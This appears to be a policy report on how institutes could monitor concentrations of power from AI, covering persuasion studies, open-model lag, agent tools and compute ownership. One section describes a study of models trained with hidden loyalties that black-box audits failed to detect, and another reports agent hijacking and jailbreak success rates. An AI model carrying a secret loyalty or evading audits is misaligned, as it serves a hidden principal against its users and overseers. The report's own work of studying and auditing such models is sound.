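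The open models were also much cheaper to run. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on the tasks that both solved every time. In the same comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

These figures bear on how easily a customer can refuse a supplier's demands. A supplier that threatens to withdraw its model has less leverage over customers who can download one that is nearly as good and cheaper. A five-year lag would be worrying whoever held the lead, so the lag is worth including among a monitor's indicators.

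The size of the gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on the measure. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was the strongest open-weight model so far, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its average progress on The Last Ones was close to that of Opus 4.6, which puts it five months behind, while its one full completion puts it three months behind Mythos Preview. It never reached the top level in the Chrome tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran, so the lag on that measure is not yet known. AISI warned that the narrowing gap did not show whether open models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that its results applied only to cyber abilities.

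Even if a monitor measured the lag exactly, its effect on power would differ from one actor to another. A short lag limits a developer whose power depends on having something nobody else has. But an actor that already has a large police force may gain power from a short lag, because it can download the model it lacked. The monitor would also have to know what the leader can do before others catch up. A four-month lead is of little use to a company selling software by annual subscription, but it could be enough for a state to break into its rivals' networks and copy whatever it wanted, and the stolen information would remain useful after the rivals caught up.

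The lag also depends on what a few companies decide to publish. The leading open-weight models in these tests came from three Chinese companies. If they stopped publishing their models' parameters, the lag would start to grow at once, but AISI would notice only when the next open model did not appear.

### Persuasion

Persuasion experiments come closer to measuring power than most of the institutes' work, because they record a change in what another person thinks or does. In Dahl's terms, they measure degree. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems or people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. Five of the eight researchers are affiliated with AISI.

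In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, for a median of 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers, and AI was more persuasive than every group.

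| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching did not improve their persuasiveness by a statistically significant amount.

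AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

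In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversations about donations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

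Monitors also need to measure opinions and actions separately. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour as well. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated. Their own experiments measured opinions and donations, but a monitor interested in elections would want to know about votes.

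The biggest unknown about any holder of a persuasive model is how many people it can reach. Suppose a campaign had such conversations with one voter in fifty, and each of those voters' opinions was still 1.9 points different months later. The average over all voters would move by about 0.04 points. A messaging platform that could start the same conversation with half of all voters would move the average by about 0.95 points, 25 times as much, with the same model. Reach depends on who owns the platforms, who holds the phone numbers and what the rules allow, and the experiments were not designed to measure any of that. The participants had also agreed to take part in a paid survey, so they were probably more willing than most voters to talk for 14 minutes.

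The monitor would also have to know who else has the model. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, campaigns and states might have better access than their opponents, or everyone might have equal access and the companies that build the models might gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. AI's lead over human debaters would be the same in all three cases, so measuring it wouldn't distinguish between them.

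An institute could partly address the supplier problem with its existing methods. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges, or against a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour. A model that argued well for one side of a question and badly for the other would favour whoever wanted the first side to win, so a test for this tilt would have every model argue both sides of each question. The institute could still conclude little about power from the result until it knew how many people talk about politics with each company's model.

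### Hidden loyalties

Someone who controls a model's training could make it secretly favour a particular person, company or government while behaving normally otherwise. Finding such a loyalty would show whom the model serves, which capability scores don't measure.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested how well auditors can detect a secret loyalty in a language model. Researchers trained models of several sizes to secretly serve a person or organisation, called the principal. The loyalty showed only under certain conditions. They then tried to detect it by sending requests and reading the answers, using five fixed techniques and Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model probes another. The auditors worked with four levels of information. At the lowest, they knew only to look for a hidden objective. Next they knew that it was a secret loyalty, then the condition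 that activated it, and finally the principal.

At the first three levels, none of the five techniques detected the loyalty in any of the trained models, after people had checked every alarm by hand. The detection rate rose only modestly when the auditors knew whom the model was loyal to. Each figure is based on 30 answers, so 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%, but chance is unlikely to explain zeros for every technique and model. Petri also missed the loyalty at the first three levels. On a seven-billion-parameter model, its automatic scores did not reliably separate the disloyal model from normal ones, though people who read the transcripts could see a difference.

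These were small models, and an auditor who could inspect a model's internal workings or its training data might do better. But AISI can usually only send requests to a model, which is the kind of access that failed here.

The experiment suggests that an institute would have to study who holds power over a model before testing it. Auditors had some chance of finding the hidden loyalty only when they knew whom to suspect. For a commercial model, the suspects might be the developer, its chief executive, a large investor, a government with influence over the company, or an employee with access to the training process. An institute could list them from ownership records, contracts and access logs, then test for loyalty to each one, which would take few resources. Detection was poor even when auditors had the right name, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that the model had no hidden loyalty.

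A clean result would also not rule out the most common way a model serves someone, which is by following instructions. The palace office in the earlier example didn't need a secretly loyal system because the system followed its instructions.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it sells, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that the information gap between companies and governments would widen unless governments began to monitor AI. But they would limit governments to seeing what a customer sees, so an institute that followed their proposal would miss internal models entirely. AISI's early access to some models helps, but its leaders have warned the prime minister about developers using models internally for long periods before release.

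The gap between internal use and release also affects the open-weight lag, which AISI calculates from release dates. If developers had been using the matching closed models internally for three months before release, the lag would be 7 to 10 months instead of 4 to 7. An institute that tested internal models as soon as staff began to use them could measure the lag properly, and nobody outside the companies is better placed to do it.

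The gap's effect on power depends on how the company uses its lead. A model that engineers are only testing for faults gives its developer little influence over anyone. The same model could speed up the company's research, win its lawsuits, or find weaknesses in its competitors' software. An assessment of power would need to establish when internal use began, who can use the model, what they use it for, and whether any government has the same access. The company would have to supply most of these facts from its own records.

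### Who decides what counts as progress

A critic could object that this approach gives power to the evaluators. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls a benchmark decides which abilities count, how to weight them and when to retire the test, and so shapes what investors, regulators and the public believe about AI. Companies have an incentive to influence those choices, which grows as more depends on the scores.

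The objection is partly right about the institutes as they are. AISI publishes more about cyber attacks than about any form of influence over institutions. The American centre's halt seems not to have covered Chinese models, so a reader who relied on its reports would learn much about the weaknesses of foreign models and little about the abilities of domestic companies. A government that was as selective with indicators of power could publish accurate figures about others and leave out its own.

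Esposito and Zhang reply that evaluators should keep their live test questions secret and publish nearly everything else: who governs the institution, how it writes questions and chooses experts, how it checks for leaks, and when it retires old questions. They also want evaluators to be independent of the companies whose models they test. In their mathematical model, they assume that publishing the questions makes a benchmark less valid, because developers can train on them, and that publishing the procedures makes it more valid by improving accountability. They measure neither effect. Their data on what a commercial platform pays experts support a separate claim, that few people can write very hard questions.

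A company can't train a model to do well on a count of its chips, so there is less reason to keep indicators of power secret than model tests. A monitor could publish its formulas, its weights and most of its data, apart from trade secrets and personal information, and let critics recalculate the results with different weights. But independence is harder to arrange, because the monitor would have to be independent of governments as well as companies, and neither AISI nor the American centre is. Kim and colleagues would give the job to experts from universities, companies, government and civil society, ideally under an established project such as Stanford University's AI Index.

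## Have the institutes measured anything beyond the models themselves?

The institutes have measured some things besides the models themselves. CAISI, the American centre, has estimated how widely people use Chinese models. AISI has catalogued the tools that developers build for AI agents and has surveyed the British public about chatbots. All three projects needed data that model testing can't provide, so they show how well the institutes handle such data.

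### Chinese models and their users

CAISI studies the adoption of foreign AI because the Commerce Department asked it to. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, assigned the renamed centre to assess "the adoption of foreign AI systems, and the state of international AI competition". The same sentence covers the capabilities of both American and adversary systems but mentions adoption only for foreign ones. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models.

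NIST published the first evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, on 30 September 2025. It compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Most of this was ordinary model testing. On software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. When CAISI tried to hijack AI agents with malicious instructions in a simulated environment, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on leading American models. That DeepSeek model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models.

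CAISI also tested whether the models repeated the claims of the Chinese Communist Party, which is closer to a question about power because it concerns whose views a model spreads. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. CAISI later ran an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points when testers asked it a set list of questions in Chinese. The average was about 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic.

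The test worked partly because CAISI knew whom to suspect, which the auditors in the secret-loyalty experiment usually did not. The scores don't show how the party's views got into the model. Moonshot AI may have trained Kimi K2 Thinking to satisfy censors, or the model may have learned from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. Either would produce a higher score in Chinese. The test also can't show whether any of the American models favors the people in power in Washington, because CAISI used those models only as a baseline for Chinese narratives.

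CAISI measured adoption by downloads, which had grown by nearly 1,000% for DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms since January 2025. Yet the same NIST summary lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lags behind American models. Both statements can be true, since the first describes growth and the second compares levels, but DeepSeek's influence depends on its level of adoption.

The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking was more useful because it compared models' downloads in their first month on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. These ratios imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1.

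| Model | Software tasks solved (SWE-bench Verified) | Science questions answered correctly (GPQA) | Downloads in the first month (R1 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 42.6% | 71.2% | over 200 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.4% | 72.6% | 100 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.2% | 83.8% | 10 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat R1 on all eight of CAISI's benchmarks and gpt-oss on seven, but it was the least downloaded of the three models. This is evidence that a monitor can't use test scores to estimate how far a model has spread.

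Download counts are a weak sign of use. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated system may download the same files every time it restarts. People who use DeepSeek's app or its paid online service download nothing. Kimi K2 Thinking is too large for most people to run on their own machines, so it may have many more users on hosted services than its downloads suggest. The counts are also grouped only by the company that made the model, so they don't show whether a student, a bank or a ministry downloaded it.

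Organizations other than the institutes have counted model downloads, which takes no skill in testing models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* describes a Stanford analysis of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of the downloads, and models from American developers for 15.8%. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported that other developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

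CAISI's expertise was more useful for measuring cost. Luong writes that Chinese developers charge far less than their global competitors. But CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to reach a similar level of performance. A low price per token saves little if a model needs many more tokens to finish a task, so measuring the real cost requires running the tasks. A monitor would need this kind of figure to judge how easily customers could leave a supplier.

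CAISI needed no legal power for any of this. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models' parameters, so CAISI could test them without the companies' consent, and the download counts were public. Academic institutions and other federal agencies helped it build some of the private benchmarks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI later tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall. The result helps describe competition between China and the United States, but not how power is divided within either country.

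### Tools for AI agents

AISI's largest study of AI use concerns agents, which need software tools to do anything beyond producing text. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) analysed 177,436 of these tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Developers mostly offer them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A small program called an MCP server might let any compatible agent read a calendar, control a web browser or send cryptocurrency.

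Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred. Stein then added servers from the Smithery registry and two well-known lists. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects without stars, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject entries that were not servers, and kept only those that clearly described their tools. This left 19,388 servers.

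The same model then sorted the tools into three types, using categories from CAISI. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also assigned each tool to one of 12 broad areas of work, based on O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. O\*NET includes a survey of workers on how much their decisions affect other people and their employer, and Stein used the answers to estimate how much is at stake when an agent does the same work.

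To check the model's labels, Stein hired 14 people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning. Each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools when choosing between perception, reasoning and action, and on 78% of servers when choosing the area of work. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because most servers belong to one area, software and IT, so people would often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

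κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of cases in which people agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For areas of work, κ among the human labellers was 0.32. With 68% of servers in software and IT, Pₑ would be about 0.49, so two labellers agreed on only about 65% of servers.

The large categories can remain reliable despite that much disagreement, but the small ones may not. Someone monitoring state power would look first at government regulatory enforcement and public safety, one of the 12 areas. Stein's main table of results combines it with healthcare, logistics and four other areas, which together hold 8,968 tools. If the model had wrongly put 1% of the roughly 120,000 software tools into public safety, it would have added about 1,200 false entries.

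Stein found that the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to records from two libraries from which programmers install software, and found that monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Use also shifted from reading to acting, with action tools rising from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, but finance had more high-stakes ones than expected from the general pattern. The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

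Two of the findings concern particular companies. Servers published by registered businesses such as PayPal, Stripe and Google held only about 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Stein also found that by February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that AI had helped to write them. Among all servers with such signs, the signs pointed to Anthropic's Claude Code in 69% and to OpenAI's products in 6%. These figures may not match market shares, because the method relies on traces such as signature lines and configuration files, and some coding assistants may leave clearer traces than others. In a test on 197 projects, the method caught only 24 of the 85 whose documentation a commercial detector judged to be AI-written.

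The study can't show who uses the tools. A download records an installation, which may never lead to use, and the figures leave out private tools and servers that run remotely. Stein suggests that downloads mostly show what developers are trying out. Locations come from internet addresses and cover only 528 of the 11,174 servers with action tools. About half of the downloads of those 528 went to the United States, but many developers rent machines in other countries, so an address may not show where they are. General-purpose tools, which rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, are even harder to interpret, because an agent with a web browser could be used to order lunch or to search for a dissident. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start to write their own tools as they need them.

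For these reasons Stein treats the catalogue as an early warning and compares it with three other methods. Company websites and news reports link uses of AI to named firms but may lack detail. Interviews and surveys of regulated companies identify users precisely and may reveal private information if they are compulsory. However, they cost more and arrive months or a year late. Usage logs held by AI companies can link accounts to groups of users, but access depends on agreements and the companies probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses. A tool for cryptocurrency wallets run by agents appeared on GitHub in January 2025, several months before the exchange Coinbase announced its own on its website. Surveys of firms had still not picked up such wallets.

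AISI carried out the study with the Bank of England, which wants early signs of agents making payments on their own. The work relied mainly on machine-learning skills, especially using a model to label a large amount of text and checking its accuracy. The same skills would work well on procurement notices or company filings. AISI needed no legal power because all the data was public. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* describes a dashboard of monthly installs that AISI also publishes. If AISI keeps it up to date, it will have the kind of regular series that Whittlestone and Clark recommended.

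### Surveys of the public

AISI has also surveyed 2,028 people, a sample representative of the British census, about their use of AI. In the past year, 33% had used it for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, including 8% who did so every week and 4% every day. The summary of AISI's Trends Report rounds the 33% up to "over a third of UK citizens". The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. There is more uncertainty about what people counted as emotional use, since the 33% could include both someone who asked a chatbot for comfort once and someone who talks to one every night.

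AISI also asked the people who reported any such use which AI products they had used. This comes close to measuring a company's reach, which the persuasion experiments couldn't do. The group numbered about 670, enough to estimate a product's share to within about four percentage points. Only about 80 people used AI this way every day, and a product's share among them could be off by as much as 11 points. Measuring shares among the most dependent users would therefore take a much larger sample.

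AISI studied dependence more directly by monitoring a Reddit community for users of Character.AI, an AI companion service. The community averaged about 33 posts an hour, but during one outage the rate rose to more than 30 times that, and many posts described anxiety, low mood or disrupted sleep. This is useful evidence about power, because a supplier has more leverage over people who suffer when it withdraws its service. But people who post in the forum are probably more attached to AI companions than most users are, and a surge of complaints may not show dependence, since people also complain loudly when an online game goes down.

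Another survey, of nearly 2,500 British voters, found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. AISI calculates that this is 13% of all eligible voters. In accompanying experiments, chatbots and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. That is reassuring about chatbots on average, but a single company could still tilt its own chatbot's answers. To judge how much that would matter, a monitor would need the 13% broken down by company.

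Social scientists designed the questions for this work and ran randomised trials. No legal power was necessary because people chose to take part. Unlike the download counts, the surveys reached users directly and could link them to particular products. But people can only report what they know. Someone whose benefits claim was flagged as suspicious by an AI system may never find out, and would honestly answer that AI has played no part in their dealings with the state.

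### Foreign adoption and domestic state use

None of these projects measured how the institutes' own governments use AI. One reason is that the use of Chinese open-weight models leaves public traces, while a government's use of AI appears mostly in contracts and internal records. Other federal offices have the job of listing the American government's uses of AI, so perhaps nobody thought to ask CAISI to do it.

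But access to data can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI is part of the same executive branch as the agencies that hold the records, and it already has a role in their purchases. According to NIST, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. In principle, the same arrangement could be used to record which agency bought a system and what for.

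CAISI's instructions and position probably matter more. Lutnick's 2025 statement directs it to develop its tests with the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Monitoring political concentration would above all require examining how those agencies use AI, but the statement mentions them only as partners. CAISI's findings on DeepSeek suited the Commerce Department, and Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". A report on how federal agencies use AI could embarrass other parts of the government, and the halt in CAISI's reports on American models since June 2026 suggests that officials could easily suppress it.

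AISI also leaves out much of what a monitor of AI power would need to track. It studies effects on society that are closely tied to progress in AI capabilities, and sets aside "more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Research that starts from new capabilities would probably miss a ministry that gained power by combining an old model with a database that nobody else has.

AISI's methods would be easier to extend than its remit. It could ask a sample of civil servants which AI systems they use, for which decisions, and who checks the results, much as it asked the public about companionship. Ministers would have to agree, and the police and intelligence officials whose answers would matter most might not be free to give them.

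## How can anyone tell who owns the world's AI compute?

Outsiders know far more about AI chips than about how a ministry uses AI. The chips cost billions of dollars, their sellers publish financial accounts, and the data centres that hold them are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes its data and code, uses this evidence to estimate who owns the chips.

It measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on the H100, a common Nvidia chip:

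H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Speed here means how many simple 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

### From a seller's accounts to a buyer's share

Epoch AI starts with the companies that sell AI chips. There are few of them, which makes them easier to track. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in early 2026. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter and sometimes the share that came from its largest customers. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI assumes these are Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

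Nvidia does not publish each customer's share of its revenue, so Epoch relies on financial analysts. Their estimates for 2024 imply that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of data centre revenue, Meta for 11%, and Amazon and Google for 8% each. Epoch then checks these shares against the buyers' own accounts. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even though it was spending heavily on AI. Epoch found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. The reasoning is sensible, but the increase is a judgement that no document confirms.

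Large buyers also pay less per chip. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar buys them (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar.

Some owners are easier to track. Epoch assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to the companies that designed them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, told investors that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment at the end of 2024. For 2025 it published only the megawatts, which reached 850 MW by December, and Epoch used that figure to work out the number of chips. Epoch then estimated that CoreWeave should have earned $4.93 billion from renting them out at typical prices, which is close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

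Epoch runs the calculation thousands of times with different plausible inputs and reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. The range covers only the uncertainties that Epoch thought to include, so it doesn't account for, say, a wrong assumption about what Nvidia means by "large cloud provider".

Sales figures also overstate how much compute is running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may take months to reach a data centre and start running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running.

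### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Sales figures don't show where the chips are, so Epoch AI also studies large data centres one at a time. It finds them through news reports and satellite images, then looks for permits and company statements about each site. The cooling equipment is the most useful thing to look at in the images, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the size of the equipment limits how much computing the site can do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that these large chillers are hard to hide.

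One of the sites is Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle runs mainly for OpenAI. A satellite image from 26 September 2025 suggested that two of its buildings were fully operational. Epoch used the cooling equipment and other records to estimate the site's IT power, the electricity available to the computers themselves, at 590 MW in March 2026.

The next step is to convert megawatts into chips. Abilene uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the older type needs about 2,080 watts per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment. At that rate, 590 MW would supply about 284,000 chips. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the site would hold about 710,000 H100e.

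Epoch estimates that Abilene has about 510,000 H100e. The gap may mean that some halls had power before they had chips, or that the 590 MW includes equipment other than computers. Epoch also checked its CoreWeave estimate by multiplying CoreWeave's 850 MW by Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt. The result was 734,000 H100e, close to its main estimate of 781,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half of CoreWeave's chips are older and less efficient, so Abilene should have a clearly higher ratio than CoreWeave. An estimate for a single site could easily be wrong by a third.

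Press reports need the same checking. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for Abilene. Epoch calculates that this many chips should cost about $20 billion, so the larger sum may include buildings or a later expansion.

Permits can make up for poor images. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch used pictures of the cooling equipment, land-use maps and gas turbine permits to estimate its power at about 691 MW, according to TechSpot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that does similar work, sells its model to companies, while Epoch publishes its method but gives few instructions for reading the images.

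Site-by-site research covers only part of the world's compute. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch was tracking more than 60 sites in July 2026, including some under construction. Together they had about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of all deployed AI compute. The rest sits in smaller or less conspicuous buildings, so Epoch can't calculate ownership shares by adding up sites.

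### The owners

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, classifies an AI supercomputer as private if a company owns it, public if a government or university does, and mixed if both do or if a government paid for more than a quarter of a private project. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

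The real shift may have been larger, because companies publish less about their machines than universities do. Although public ownership has fallen, governments can still rent compute from cloud companies, and a monitor that counted only state-owned machines would miss whatever they rented.

The newest estimates for individual companies are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) lists Epoch's figures for the next four companies: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Epoch AI puts the five companies' combined share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

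Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google own about 11 million H100e out of 20 million worldwide, or 55%. This contradicts Stead and Hobbs's claim that the three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch's newsletter has said "about two-thirds", but for five companies, including Meta and Oracle. The most likely explanation is that someone attributed the five companies' share to three of them.

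A different statistic may have added to the confusion. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 58% of the capacity of the largest class of data centres, but those centres are also used for ordinary computing such as storing files. The error matters because Meta, unlike the other four, has no cloud business, so a young AI company could not rent its chips.

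The estimates have other weaknesses. Most of Google's compute is in chips it designed, and Epoch's range for these runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a gap equal to about 7% of the world total. Epoch also assigns ownership informally. For example, it credits xAI with all of the Colossus 2 data centre, though outside investors own part of it.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the figures would leave out most of the chips in use a year later.

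China's share is the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies had bought just over 5% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls. In separate work, it estimated that the chips smuggled over 2024 and 2025 were equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Adding them would raise China's share to between 6.5% and 13%.

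China's share of the world's AI compute looks several times larger when measured by AI computing hubs instead of chips. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* describes an Oxford University count in which American companies run 87 hubs, about two-thirds of the total, and Chinese companies run 39, about 30%. A hub count is useful for showing which countries have no local supplier, but it counts a small site the same as an enormous one.

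### Owners, users and governments

Ownership is only one way to describe who controls compute. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which company A owns 50, company B owns 30 and company C owns 20. An AI laboratory owns none but rents 30 units from A and 20 from B. All the data centres are in one country.

| | Units owned | Units used | Units within its legal reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | 20 | – |
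| Company B | 30 | 10 | – |
| Company C | 20 | 20 | – |
| Laboratory | 0 | 50 | – |
| Government | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Company A owns the most compute, at 50%, and the laboratory uses the most, also at 50%. The government neither owns nor uses any, but it could control all of it by ordering the companies to reserve capacity for its own projects, cut off a customer, or shut down.

Someone studying competition between companies would need the first two columns together. The laboratory is the largest user, but A could take away 30 of its 50 units, so its position depends on a contract. Someone monitoring political concentration would need the last column most, along with facts that chip counts don't include, such as whether the government needs a court's permission to give these orders and whether the companies could refuse.

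Legal reach is also harder to calculate than the example suggests, because a government can act on a company through its head office as well as its buildings. If B moved its data centres abroad, the first government could still put pressure on B's directors, and the foreign government could seize the machines. Both would have some hold over the same 30 units, so governments' shares could add up to more than 100%. The American government can reach the five largest owners through their head offices, which gives it some hold over at least 71% of compute, wherever the chips are.

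Nobody can give a comparable figure for compute by location, because Epoch's ownership estimates leave out where the chips are and its map of sites covers only about a quarter of the world's compute. Public data are therefore thinnest on location, which matters most for political power.

### Why leases are the hardest part to see

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates who uses the chips, building on more tentative estimates from May. It covers five developers at the end of 2025. The table shows these estimates beside the ownership estimates.

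| Company | Owned, million H100e | Used for its own AI development and services, million H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Google (DeepMind) | 5 | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | no estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | no estimate |
| Meta (Superintelligence Labs) | 2.25 | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) |
| Oracle | just over 1 | no estimate |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | no estimate |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.55 | 0.6 (0.55–0.7) |
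| OpenAI | very little | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |

OpenAI owned almost no compute but probably used the most of the five, though its estimated range overlaps with DeepMind's. The five together used about 6 million H100e, less than 40% of the 16 million that may have been running. Much of the rest probably runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open-weight models.

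Leases are hard to see because they leave little physical evidence. A purchase appears in the seller's revenue, and a new building appears in satellite images. When a cloud company rents an existing data centre to a new customer, no chips move and the building looks the same. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry for one site in Nebraska, lists 237 MW of IT power, a capacity of 199,000 H100e and Google as the owner. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative".

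A lease can change who uses compute without changing a table of who owns it. In 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was more than half of the compute xAI owned at the end of 2025, so the deal gave a rival the use of much of xAI's compute.

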